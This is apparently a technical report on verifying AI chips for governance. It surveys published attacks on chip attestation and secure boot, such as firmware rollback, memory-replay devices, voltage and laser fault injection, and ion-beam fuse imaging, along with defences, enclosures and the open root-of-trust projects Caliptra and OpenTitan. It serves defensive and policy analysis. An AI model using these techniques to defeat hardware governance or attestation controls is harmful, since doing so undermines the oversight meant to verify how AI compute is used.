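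Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root secret using software alone. They exploited a known flaw in outdated firmware to run their own code on the processor's security controller. AMD had prevented software from reading the fuses that held the secret but not from programming more of them, which was enough to work out the secret. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including one with every security fix.

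AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step of this attack a legacy problem that the company fixed in 2021. The fix protects owners who keep their firmware current, but an operator who wants to cheat would install firmware from before the fix, and the attack assumes they can. Shen and Qin suggest including the firmware's hash in the key calculation, as DICE does. This would stop one of their two methods, but stopping the other requires a write lock on the fuses.

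*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker may not need a key to falsify an attestation. The attack uses a device, built from $159 of parts, that drops selected writes to a server's memory, so the processor keeps using old data. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this replay attack because it hides the data without showing whether it is current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used the device to replace the record of what their own virtual machine had started with, and Intel's genuine firmware then signed the false record. Revoking stolen keys would not stop this attack, because it doesn't use any. The attack requires control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device, both of which an operator has.

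That same month, *Mior* (2026) described a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can also produce valid reports with false contents. The attack redirects the security controller's memory accesses during start-up, so the controller treats protections as set up when they are not.

The three memory devices would not work the same way against Caliptra, which keeps its keys and running firmware in memory inside the chip, with no exposed wiring to tap. An operator would have to attack the chip itself or find a flaw in Caliptra's firmware. But Caliptra's reports about the rest of an AI chip are less secure if the firmware for those other parts runs from external memory. Caliptra could correctly report the hash of the code that a processor loaded, while a device on the memory bus changed what the processor did afterwards.

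## Physical attacks on fuses and boot checks, and the defences

An operator who cannot forge a signature or find a bug in the firmware can still attack the chip physically. The cheapest method is fault injection, briefly disturbing the chip to cause an error they can exploit. With better equipment, the operator can open the package and read or alter the circuits directly.

### How a correct check gives the wrong answer

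Checking a signature takes a small processor millions of steps, but whether the firmware runs depends on a few instructions at the end. The verification routine returns "valid" or "invalid", and the processor then starts the firmware or stops. If a brief drop in voltage makes the processor skip the instruction that would have stopped it, the chip runs forged firmware even though the signature check correctly rejected it.

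The version check can fail in the same way. Suppose the fuses hold a minimum version of 8 and the operator loads version 7. A fault could make the processor skip the comparison. It could also corrupt the minimum to 0 while the chip copies it from the fuses, so that the chip accepts version 7. The fuses still hold 8, and the signature on version 7 is genuine.

Attackers cause these faults with dips in the supply voltage, with electromagnetic pulses from a small coil above the chip, or with a laser. A voltage dip is cheap to produce but disturbs everything that shares the supply. An electromagnetic pulse affects a smaller area. A laser can change a single bit, but the attacker has to expose the silicon first.

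Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, so time matters a great deal. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Someone who has five minutes alone with a server and can try once a second has about a 3% chance of succeeding. An operator who leaves the equipment running for a day makes 86,400 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. The chip could lock itself after too many failed starts, but ordinary power problems also cause failed starts, and few data centres would buy chips that such problems might permanently disable.

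The operator can also practise on spare chips, ruining some of them, but designers can't test their defences as thoroughly. *InjectV* (2026), which presents a simulator for finding these weaknesses, says that trying every combination of timing, location and chip state on real hardware is intractable. The simulator's guided search was 24 times as efficient as random attempts on a set of PIN-checking programs. Keysight, a company that tests chips, reports in its *Security Highlight* (2025) that even 20 lines of code often contain about 20 opportunities for a useful fault, and the designer has to close all of them because an attacker needs only one.

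### The RP2350 challenge

The best public evidence comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched it in August 2024 with unusually strong protection for its price. It has secure boot, antifuse memory with access locks, and detectors that halt the chip when the voltage glitches. A "redundancy coprocessor" checks that the boot code runs in the expected order. The fuses hold eight copies of each of the most important settings, and the hardware treats a setting as on if at least three of its copies are on. Raspberry Pi also published the boot ROM's code.

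Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a 128-bit secret from the antifuse memory. Nobody managed it in the first month, so the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, each of which received the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. The joint paper *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks. The costs below are Keysight's estimates.

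| Attack | What it defeated | Equipment cost | Fixed in the 2025 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fault in the fuse memory (Aedan Cullen) | The settings that disable debugging and spare processor cores | Well under $1,000 | Yes |
| Voltage glitch (Marius Muench) | The rule that only signed firmware may choose where a restart begins | Relatively low | Yes |
| Laser pulse (Kévin Courdesses) | The signature check | Under €1,000, home-built | Yes |
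| Two electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | The access lock on the fuse memory | Not estimated | Yes |
| Imaging with an ion beam (IOActive) | The secrecy of the stored bits | $400–600 an hour to rent, with an operator | No |

Several of these attacks got past a defence that the designers had built to stop them. To detect power faults, the RP2350 read a known value from the fuse memory close to each important setting. If the known value came back wrong, the chip would reject the setting. But after a power fault, the memory could keep returning the last value it had read. The check therefore passed, and the chip also used the known value as its settings, which happened to leave debugging on.

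In Muench's attack, the code that accepted a restart command was hardened against faults, but the code that carried it out was not, because its developers assumed that its inputs were already safe. Courdesses made the chip hash genuine firmware while a different program was set to run.

Muench spent several months on the project and hit many dead ends. But Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in a row, and the cost of laser attacks. Laser equipment has become much cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* puts commercial systems at up to $150,000 and effective budget ones at $10,000, and describes plans for a home-built version at around $500.

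Raspberry Pi released a corrected chip, the A4 revision, in July 2025. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, it has a new boot ROM and altered circuitry around the fuse memory. The company stopped making the old revision and withdrew unsold stock. Chips already in products kept the old ROM, but owners could block two of the attacks by programming fuses that disable the features involved.

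The corrected chip's defences held for just over a year. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026), an intern at the French security company Ledger, used a laser to reopen the chip's debug port and read a 128-bit test secret. The laser changed two bits in an ordinary register that can override the eight fuse copies disabling debugging while the chip runs. The fuses themselves were unchanged. The attack worked even with the voltage detectors at their most sensitive setting. Once the laser was calibrated, Plin could restore debug access in as little as five seconds, and the access lasted until the next cold reset.

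To find the right spot, Plin photographed the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch, which narrowed the laser search to about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. Plin's equipment cost about $250,000, far more than the home-built laser that defeated the first version. The repairs may have made an attack more expensive, but Plin didn't test whether cheaper equipment would also work. Plin also ran test firmware on the chip beforehand to map its sensitive points. A governed AI chip should refuse such firmware, but an attacker could run it on an unlocked development sample, so the manufacturer would need to keep close track of those samples.

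Plin concludes that firmware cannot fully prevent this attack, because the attacker can act before the firmware starts. Redundancy has to extend from the fuses to the register that grants access.

### Photographing the fuses

IOActive, an American security company, attacked the antifuses themselves with a technique that factories use to investigate faulty chips. The company's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) describes how an ion beam charges the exposed memory, making programmed bits look different from blank ones under a microscope.

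The image shows bits only in neighbouring pairs, and a pair looks blank only if both bits are 0. If every bit of a secret is paired with a 0, the image therefore reveals the whole secret. If a 128-bit secret fills both halves of 64 pairs, an attacker still has to guess the equivalent of about 76 bits on average, which is beyond most attackers but not clearly beyond a state.

IOActive recommends storing the opposite of each secret bit beside it, so that every pair looks the same. This halves the available space. IOActive expects that an attacker could get around this defence by using the ion beam to cut or ground the wiring of one bit in each pair. Raspberry Pi therefore suggests storing a longer random block in this way and hashing it to obtain the secret, so that a single misread bit would produce the wrong secret.

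An ion-beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars, but university laboratories rent theirs out. IOActive estimates that developing the method takes one to two weeks and that each chip takes one to two days after that. It tested only one memory design, made on a 40-nanometre process. The company expects the technique to work widely, but AI chips have much smaller features, and nobody has shown what the attack would cost on them.

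The danger is to device secrets, since public key hashes and version numbers are not secret.

### Attacks on server processors

Expensive processors have had similar weaknesses. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash programmer to attack the security processor that serves as the root of trust inside AMD's EPYC server chips. A voltage fault made the boot ROM accept the researchers' public key, and the processor then ran their firmware. The attack worked on all three generations that then supported AMD's encryption for virtual machines. Once they had found the right settings for a particular processor, the attack ran automatically.

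AMD responded that the attack mattered little in practice because it requires physical access to a server. TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* reports Buhren's reply that an attacker can use any EPYC processor and does not need access to the one running the victim's workload. An attacker could extract the keys from a second-hand chip and use them to sign attestations for a fake server elsewhere. The researchers could also calculate a chip's attestation keys for every firmware version. Shen and Qin later did the same on one processor generation using only software.

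The problem has continued in newer products. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* summarises an AMD bulletin on voltage faults in the Ryzen 8600G, a desktop processor from the next generation, Zen 4. An operator may not need to induce a fault. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* covers a software-only attack on EPYC chips, disclosed in April 2026, that also forges attestation reports.

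Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor for cars and other machines, had a hidden bootloader for factory testing. Fuses disabled it before sale, but in 2021 researchers in Berlin, including Krachenfels, used a voltage fault to turn it back on and ran their own code with the highest privileges.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on the boot chain of a current data-centre AI chip. This is weak evidence that the chips are secure, because hundreds of hobbyists can afford to ruin a few RP2350s, but a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. A state that broke a GPU's boot chain would also have strong reason to keep the attack secret.

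### What each defence costs

Most software defences rely on repetition. A hardened boot ROM might finish its signature check like this:

```
result = verify(firmware)            # VALID or INVALID
if result != VALID: halt
wait for a random time
if NOT(result) != NOT(VALID): halt   # same test, inverted bits
start firmware
```

An attacker now has to disturb both tests. If each fault works once in 10,000 attempts and the two are independent, both will work about once in 100 million attempts, or about three years at one attempt a second. But settings that skip one comparison will often skip a similar one nearby. If the second fault works one time in ten when the first does, the attacker needs about 28 hours. Hextree triggered its double fault on the RP2350 with reasonable reliability, so 28 hours is the safer figure to plan with.

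The second test adds almost no time. Checking that it remains in the compiled code takes more work, because the compiler, which turns source code into instructions, may delete a test that looks redundant. Tools that turn a hardware design into circuits may also remove duplicate logic.

Another simple defence is to use result codes that differ in many bits. If a program uses 1 for "valid" and 0 for "invalid", one flipped bit turns failure into success. OpenTitan's code uses 11100111001 for true and 00111010100 for false. These differ in eight places, so a fault that flips only a few bits of one code produces a value that matches neither. The codes don't help if the processor skips the test.

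Random delays make the attacker guess when the check will happen, though they also make the chip start slightly more slowly. If the check can happen at any of 100 moments, the attacker's success rate drops about a hundredfold. However, Hextree found that measurements from outside the RP2350 could reveal its delays.

Sensors can halt the chip when they detect an abnormal voltage or unexpected light. A sensitive setting catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, which are a risk on AI chips because the load changes abruptly when thousands of circuits start work together. A designer could use strict limits during start-up, when the load is light, and looser ones afterwards. Even at the highest sensitivity, the RP2350's detectors missed enough voltage glitches for an attack to be feasible, and Hextree's electromagnetic pulses were too localised to trigger them. *Embedded Off-Switches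 for AI Compute* suggests wiping the chip's remaining usage allowance whenever a detector fires. The operator would then need a new licence after each detected attempt, and a regulator might notice the unusual demand.

OpenTitan runs two copies of its main processor. The second executes the same instructions a few clock cycles behind the first, so a single pulse hits the two copies at different points in the program. A circuit raises an alarm if their outputs differ. The second copy roughly doubles the area of the processor core, but the core is small beside an AI chip. The design doesn't protect circuits outside the two copies, which would include a register like the one Plin attacked.

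In FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest going further by using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and requiring two of the three to agree, so that one flawed or corrupt design could not approve anything alone. They warn that buying from more manufacturers may also make it more likely that one processor is compromised and can sabotage the chip.

Designers can also cover sensitive circuits with a fine metal mesh that blocks probes and detects cuts. The mesh takes up wiring space and usually protects only the front of the chip. Lasers normally enter through the back, where the silicon lets infrared light pass.

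The last defence is to avoid storing secrets in readable form. Caliptra and OpenTitan scramble theirs, so photographs of the fuses are not enough to reveal them, but the scrambling key may be the same in every chip of a design. A safer source for the key is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. A PUF needs error correction because its measurements vary with temperature and age. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key still travels through the chip's wires whenever it is used, and an attacker with a laser or a microscopic probe may be able to read it there.

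### What the designers promise

Caliptra's threat model assumes an attacker who can reach every external pin, aim electromagnetic pulses at the package, and heat it or pour liquid nitrogen over it. It excludes attacks that remove the package lid. It therefore covers voltage glitches and attacks like Hextree's, but not Courdesses's laser attack or the attacks by Plin and IOActive.

The back of the silicon is fairly easy to reach on an AI chip. Manufacturers normally mount large processors face down, so the back lies directly beneath the lid or heat sink. The RP2350 attackers, by contrast, had to grind away part of the package.

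CHIPS Alliance also lists the expected defences for each asset. To protect the keys that authenticate firmware from glitching, it calls for repeated decisions, error checks on values read from fuses, and monitoring of the chip's environment. For the version number in the fuses, it lists only monitoring and protection of the environment, so a verifier who cares about rollback should also ask for repeated decisions and error checks. Each chipmaker has to supply its own voltage sensors, because these are analogue and Caliptra's published code describes digital logic. Two chips with the same Caliptra design may therefore differ greatly in how well they resist glitches.

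The threat model mentions photographing the fuses, despite the general exclusion, and recommends shielding them. The advice is sensible, but it gives a verifier no figure for how long the shield would protect the fuses.

In 2022 Pascal Nasahl and colleagues released SYNFI, a tool that analyses a chip's circuit diagram before manufacture to find how faults could affect the chip. They used it on OpenTitan and found critical weaknesses in a version of its AES encryption circuit that lacked fault protection. They then designed countermeasures, tested the circuit again and contributed the changes to the project. Open designs should improve this way, but analysing a circuit diagram can't show how a finished chip responds to a laser or how well its sensors work. OpenTitan does not seem to have had a public contest to attack finished chips, like the one Raspberry Pi held.

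### One chip or a hundred thousand

A laboratory attack on one chip is serious if other chips share its secret, but much less so if the operator has to repeat the work on every chip. According to IOActive, attacks on antifuses add little risk for a product with a different secret in each device, but a lot for one with a shared secret.

The table applies the RP2350 prices to a large data centre. It assumes eight-hour days of rented machine time and uses Keysight's figure of under $100 for a modchip, a small circuit that injects the right fault every time the chip starts.

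| Attack | One chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing the fuses of every chip | $3,200–9,600 | $320–960 million |
| Fitting every chip with a modchip | Up to $100 | Up to $10 million |
| Photographing one chip to get a shared secret | $3,200–9,600 | $3,200–9,600 |

These figures leave out research, labour and ruined chips, and an AI chip would probably cost more to attack. Even so, 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each are worth $3 billion, so cost alone might not deter a determined owner from taking the most expensive route. The time required might, since 50 ion-beam machines taking one to two days per chip would need five to eleven years. Imaging also destroys the chip, leaving the operator with only an identity that a computer can imitate.

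The modchip is the greater danger because technicians could install copies once a skilled team had developed one, although development could take months for a well-protected AI chip. A data centre may also restart its chips so rarely that the fault the modchip causes at start-up has to work only a few times a year.

Secure boot limits what an attacker gains from breaking into a chip, because no attack on a chip yields the manufacturer's signing key. Designers should also give each chip its own device secret and debug credentials. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends putting several separate security blocks on every path that computation or data can take, so that an attacker who edits the circuits has to find and alter all of them on every chip.

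A one-off attack may still reveal something reusable. Buhren and Krachenfels used their access to decrypt AMD firmware that outsiders could not otherwise study. If decrypted firmware contains a bug, an operator can exploit it on every chip with software alone. Publishing the firmware from the start removes the attacker's advantage, since defenders can look for the same bugs.

Petrie and Aarne note that the number of chips an attacker must break depends on the goal. One may be enough to steal a model's weights, while escaping a licence requirement on a large scale could take thousands or millions.

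### What an enclosure adds

A sealed enclosure makes it harder to reach the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it, so it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a project could adapt existing seals and cameras to AI hardware within one to three years. Some Cold War seals could be defeated, but an operator would have to defeat thousands of seals without making a visible mistake.

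Random inspection works well against attacks on many chips. Suppose inspectors examine 50 of 10,000 enclosures, and the seals reliably show tampering. If the operator has opened 1,000 enclosures, the chance of missing all the opened ones is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If the operator has opened only ten, the chance is about 95%. Tamper evidence is therefore a good complement to giving each chip its own secret, since an attacker must then open many enclosures, but it protects a shared secret poorly, since opening one may be enough.

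A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to a break-in automatically. Sensors measure the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls, and a battery keeps them working if the power fails. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the chip after a break-in. The first is a surge from charged capacitors, which designers could add to existing boards. The second is large numbers of antifuses spread through the chip, which designers would have to plan from the start. The third, which is still experimental, is a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot.

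The mesh can also serve as a PUF, so cutting it destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but measuring the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds.

Four products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, are certified to the highest level of the FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

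AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security modules that engineers developed this technology for. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling requires holes in the enclosure, and liquid cooling requires pipes through the wall or a heat exchanger built into it.

Repairs are another difficulty, because every authorised opening of a sealed rack gives the operator a chance to disguise an attack as maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would be involved in about 14 stops a year. Many would not require opening the rack, but some would. Smaller enclosures reduce this problem but need closer integration with each chip. Alternatively, the rack could include spare GPUs and stay shut until too many had failed.

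If false alarms caused one enclosure in 1,000 to destroy its chip each year, an operator with 100,000 chips costing $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year. Petrie and Aarne guess that a data centre would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support at the highest level. For a $30,000 chip, those limits are $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000, which would have to cover all the governance hardware, including the enclosure.

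## Open root-of-trust projects: OpenTitan, Caliptra and others

An enclosure can keep the operator away from a processor, but nobody can tell from the outside what the processor does. If its designers publish the design, the operator and the verifier can each read it. OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best-developed open roots of trust. Both publish their circuits as source code. Software tools turn this code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout that a chip factory, or foundry, can manufacture.

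Parts of a finished chip remain closed. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists the analogue circuits, the foundry's components and some vendor software as proprietary, and CHIPS Alliance leaves similar parts out of Caliptra's scope.

| Part | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Digital circuits | Published | Published |
| Boot ROM | Published | Published |
| Later firmware | Published, though a vendor may add closed software | Published for Caliptra's core; each chipmaker adds its own for the rest of the chip |
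| Tests | Published | Published |
| Fuse memory block | Proprietary | The chipmaker supplies it |
| Analogue sensors and noise source | Proprietary | The chipmaker supplies them |
| Foundry's cells and memories | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Signing keys and factory set-up | Private | Private |

The closed parts can undermine the open ones. For example, a chip makes some of its keys from random numbers supplied by the noise source. If a manufacturer built a noise source whose output it could secretly predict, it could work out those keys even if the published code ran exactly as written.

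### OpenTitan's route into products

According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company had used security chips from other suppliers in its devices since 2009 and concluded by 2014 that it needed its own. It started OpenTitan with lowRISC and other partners in 2018 and announced the project in 2019. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began producing Earl Grey, OpenTitan's standalone chip, in February 2025. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that the chip was in commercially available Chromebooks and that it expected to deploy the chip in its own data centres later that year.

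lowRISC runs the project's governing board, technical committee and working groups. Anyone may read, copy and alter the design under a permissive licence, but paying members also receive documents and other material that the public does not. Control over the public code is also separate from control over a particular chip. A change in the repository has no effect on chips already in service, and whoever holds a chip's signing keys can install firmware that was never in the repository.

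Google reports that the project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of the design's code and intended functions. This is a high standard for open hardware, but a circuit can pass every test and still misbehave in a situation that nobody thought to test.

Google also asked an outside laboratory to attack the finished chips. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes opening the package and using lasers, electromagnetic pulses and measurements of emitted light on both engineering samples and production chips. The institute published its testing tools so that others can repeat the experiments, but it did not list what it found. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* mentions "several hardening measures" that will benefit future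 versions. A verifier would want to know which weaknesses prompted these measures, and whether the chips now in Chromebooks have those weaknesses.

Repeating the tests is hard because, according to lowRISC, the existing OpenTitan chips are not sold on the open market. A researcher without a partner's help might have to remove one from a Chromebook. The RP2350, by contrast, was cheap and anyone could buy it.

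Darjeeling, the version for building into larger chips, has one announced user, the chip designer Rivos, which chose it for its server processors. According to OpenTitan, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had loaded the secrets into a root of trust based on Darjeeling. A third version, Peppermint, is for wearables and other small devices.

In July 2026 lowRISC published the roadmap for Earl Grey 2. Besides the new quantum-resistant signatures, the main change is optional support for CHERI, a technology that attaches limits to the memory addresses a program uses. If a bug makes the program read or write outside those limits, the hardware blocks the access. lowRISC says it is making the change because attackers now use AI to find software flaws, more than half of which involve memory errors of this kind. CHERI also lets designers divide firmware into compartments, so that an attacker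 who breaks into one does not automatically control the others. That would suit governance firmware, in which code for communicating with the operator has to run beside code that enforces limits on the operator.

Earl Grey 2 will also have a faster connection for data-centre equipment and fit in a chip of similar size, thanks to a newer manufacturing process. Design work is due to continue into 2027, so a verifier could not count on having finished chips soon.

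### Caliptra's four founders

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in October 2022. Microsoft and Google had each wanted suppliers to build roots of trust into their chips, and AMD wanted to satisfy both with one design, according to SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*. The founders kept the scope small so that many companies could agree on the design and fit it into very different products.

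The first generation of Caliptra worked only in passive mode, recording the chip's other firmware without approving it. It left updates and recovery to other components on the chip or the circuit board. Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, which includes a second small processor and controllers for the fuses and life-cycle states. Some of the added circuits come from OpenTitan, so the two projects are not fully independent.

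Caliptra 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) released in October 2025, adds protection for the keys that encrypt storage drives and a quantum-resistant method for exchanging keys. In *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. The core also needs 585 kilobytes of working memory, according to *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025). If a gate takes four transistors and a bit of memory takes six, the total is roughly 35 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so Caliptra would add less than 0.05%, which makes cost a weak reason to leave it out of an AI chip.

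Anyone can contribute code, attend meetings or build Caliptra into a chip. But according to CHIPS Alliance, a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and controls the project's rules and trademark. Three founders can therefore overrule the fourth, and two can block a change. All four companies are American, so a Chinese verifier would have no vote on the next version, although it could read the whole design.

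The licence allows anyone to modify Caliptra, but the founders discourage this. CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use the reference code unchanged, and AMD's and Microsoft's engineers told the industry in 2022 that Caliptra was not meant for vendor-specific features. The founders can enforce this to some extent through the trademark. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a product has to complete a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. A company could still sell an altered design under another name, so a verifier should look for the audit instead of accepting phrases such as "based on Caliptra".

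### Which chips contain it

SemiAnalysis expected in 2022 that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought, and that both would have it in their own chips in 2024. Microsoft wrote of "broad adoption" in October 2025 but did not name any chips.

Most of the products that makers name as including Caliptra are server management controllers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chips. ASPEED's *Server Management* describes Caliptra as part of the AST2700, the company's latest baseboard management controller, and the trade publication ServeTheHome also reports this. In such a chip, Caliptra can attest to the controller's firmware, but a verifier cannot use it to learn what the GPUs in the same server are doing.

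None of the four founders appears to have documented Caliptra in an AI processor that customers can buy today. They may have included it without saying so, but a verifier needs to know whether a chip uses Caliptra, and in which version and mode. Microsoft's own security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, is easy to confuse with Caliptra. Kelly says that this chip, which protects encryption keys, went into all new Azure servers in 2025, but lists Caliptra as a separate technology.

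A governance agreement signed now therefore could not assume that AI chips already installed have Caliptra. It could require Caliptra in future chips, and Nvidia and AMD would find it hard to argue that this was technically unreasonable, because they helped design it.

### The 2023 audit

Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine version 0.9 of Caliptra before the first full release. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes a 30 person-day review of the boot ROM, the first updatable code and the main firmware. The hardware design was out of scope, but the reviewers consulted it and briefly checked the circuit for elliptic-curve signatures.

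They reported 26 findings, none of them critical: two high-severity, five medium, six low and 13 informational. The more worrying of the two high-severity flaws was in the boot ROM, which shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip. A lock was meant to keep them from interfering with each other, but the ROM's check that it held the lock left a short gap. Malicious code elsewhere on the chip could use that gap to make the ROM verify genuine firmware and then run something else.

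The other high-severity flaw affected attestation. Caliptra derives separate signing keys for different parts of a chip, and adding a branch to the key hierarchy could change a key in an existing branch. A chip might then sign its answer to a challenge with one key and send the certificate for another. A verifier would reject the answer and might accuse an honest operator of cheating.

One medium-severity finding shows why auditors need to check the compiled code as well as the source. The ROM's defence against glitches was supposed to wait for a random time before repeating a check. Kisliakov and colleagues read the machine code and found that the processor read the value twice at a fixed interval and waited only afterwards, when the delay did little good. Caliptra's developers added another delay and comparison. The auditors compared the whole approach to whack-a-mole, since programmers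 have to protect each vulnerable step by hand, and urged the project to add hardware defences such as voltage sensors.

The auditors checked the repairs in October 2023. They wrote in their summary that all the findings were fixed, but their table lists one informational item as "risk accepted", so 25 were fixed and one was deliberately left unfixed.

The auditors had thirty person-days, which is not much time to review code that nobody can change after manufacture. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, but it contains hundreds of "unsafe" blocks where the programmer switches off some of those protections. The auditors praised the choice of Rust and found only one minor case of memory corruption. They said there were too many unsafe blocks to examine in full, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside.

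They had a broader objection to the design at the time. Another processor on the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not reliably measure that processor's own code, so the other processor was the real root of trust for measurement. They recommended letting Caliptra load its own firmware. Subsystem mode, added later, largely solves this problem, but chips in passive mode still have it.

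### Later reviews and the flaws of 2026

CHIPS Alliance says that reviewers in the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme have since examined the hardware design as well as the ROM and firmware. Microsoft says that independent firms also formally verify each release, meaning that they prove mathematically that a circuit has particular properties. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes further testing for version 2.2 by lowRISC, Google and Microsoft, including tests with random inputs chosen to reach unusual states.

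A SAFE review records that an approved company examined the firmware in a standard way. NCC Group's *OCP SAFE how to* explains that a review has no pass or fail result, though it is easy to mistake for a certificate. According to Fox-IT, the device's vendor decides whether to publish the results, but has to publish them to claim the programme's endorsement. A verifier should therefore read the list of unresolved issues, and ask a vendor with no published review whether it commissioned one.

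In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw that reviews had missed in the boot ROM of versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. When a running chip updated its firmware, the ROM could check the new code in memory that another processor could modify, and only then copy it to protected memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), the US government's public entry for the flaw, explains that an attacker could alter the code between the check and the copy. Attestation would still report the hash of the original code. Hudson and Bosch found the same kind of mistake in Boot Guard machines in 2019, as did the auditors in Caliptra's hashing circuit in 2023.

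The project rated the flaw's severity at only 5.6 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already control the firmware of the subsystem's second processor. That rating makes sense for a cloud company, but a verifier might rate the flaw much higher, because an operator who wants to cheat needs a chip that runs altered firmware while attesting to approved firmware.

A more serious flaw, which the project disclosed in June, may have provided the required foothold. It was rated 7.2 and affected the main firmware of several 2.x releases. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, Caliptra misread the result of a function and could let the second processor's firmware skip verification during an update without a restart. An operator whose chip runs affected versions of both the ROM and the firmware might be able to use the June flaw to take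 over the second processor, and then the August flaw to hide a change to Caliptra. Whether this would work depends on how the chipmaker connected the memory.

A third flaw concerned debug access. The chip was supposed to accept an unlocking message only if the debug authority had issued it for that chip. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*, affected versions could accept a message issued for a different chip with the same debug key. The project considers the practical impact limited because the message must still answer a fresh challenge. But an operator might request permission to debug a broken chip and use the resulting message to unlock a working one.

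New firmware can fix the June flaw. The August flaw and the debug flaw are at least partly in the ROM, so they can't be fully fixed in chips already manufactured with it. There may be few such chips, because the 2.1 hardware design was less than a year old at the time and a chip usually takes longer than that to go from design to customers. Chipmakers probably had time to correct the ROM first. Having that time is the best practical argument for publishing a design well before anyone manufactures it.

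### TROPIC01 and Baochip

Two smaller projects are partly open, to different degrees. One is TROPIC01, a security chip from Tropic Square, a Czech company that grew out of the maker of Trezor, a hardware wallet for cryptocurrency. Tropic Square publishes detailed documentation and parts of the design, but not everything needed to reproduce the chip. It invites outsiders to audit the chip without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Trezor uses TROPIC01 in one of its wallets alongside a conventional, closed security chip, so that an attacker should have to defeat both. The two sides of a treaty could do the same, each choosing one of the chips.

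Baochip-1x comes from Andrew Huang, an engineer known for taking hardware apart and explaining how it works. He calls it mostly open. The circuits that compute on data are published, while the internal bus, the USB connection's electrical interface and analogue parts such as the clock generator and voltage regulators remain closed. He argues that the closed parts mainly carry data or power. That reasoning is sensible for most users, but a state might object that a malicious bus could change an instruction on its way to the processor. Huang also chose packaging that makes the silicon easier to inspect, and he sells the chip to the public.

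Neither is suitable as a root of trust inside an AI processor, because both are separate chips made on older processes. They are more useful as evidence that small companies can publish much of a security chip's design and still get it manufactured, and that people outside a consortium can then buy the chip and try to break it.

### Who gains more from publication

Supporters of open designs argue that more people look for mistakes and that everyone can check the repairs. The Caliptra audit only partly supports this, because Microsoft paid for it, and a company with a secret design can also pay auditors. But with an open design, a rival state can hire its own auditors without asking permission and read the code change that fixed each problem the audit found. This matters because states that distrust each other could hardly accept a summary from an auditor the other side had paid.

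Publication also helps attackers. An operator with the ROM's source code can find the signature check and rehearse a glitch in simulation before touching a chip. Secrecy would delay that operator, perhaps by months, but it would not stop a state. Temkin found the flaw in Nvidia's closed Tegra ROM, and Buhren and Krachenfels decrypted AMD's hidden firmware after breaking into a single chip. Because one successful attack can reveal what was hidden, secrecy is a poor basis for an agreement meant to last for years.

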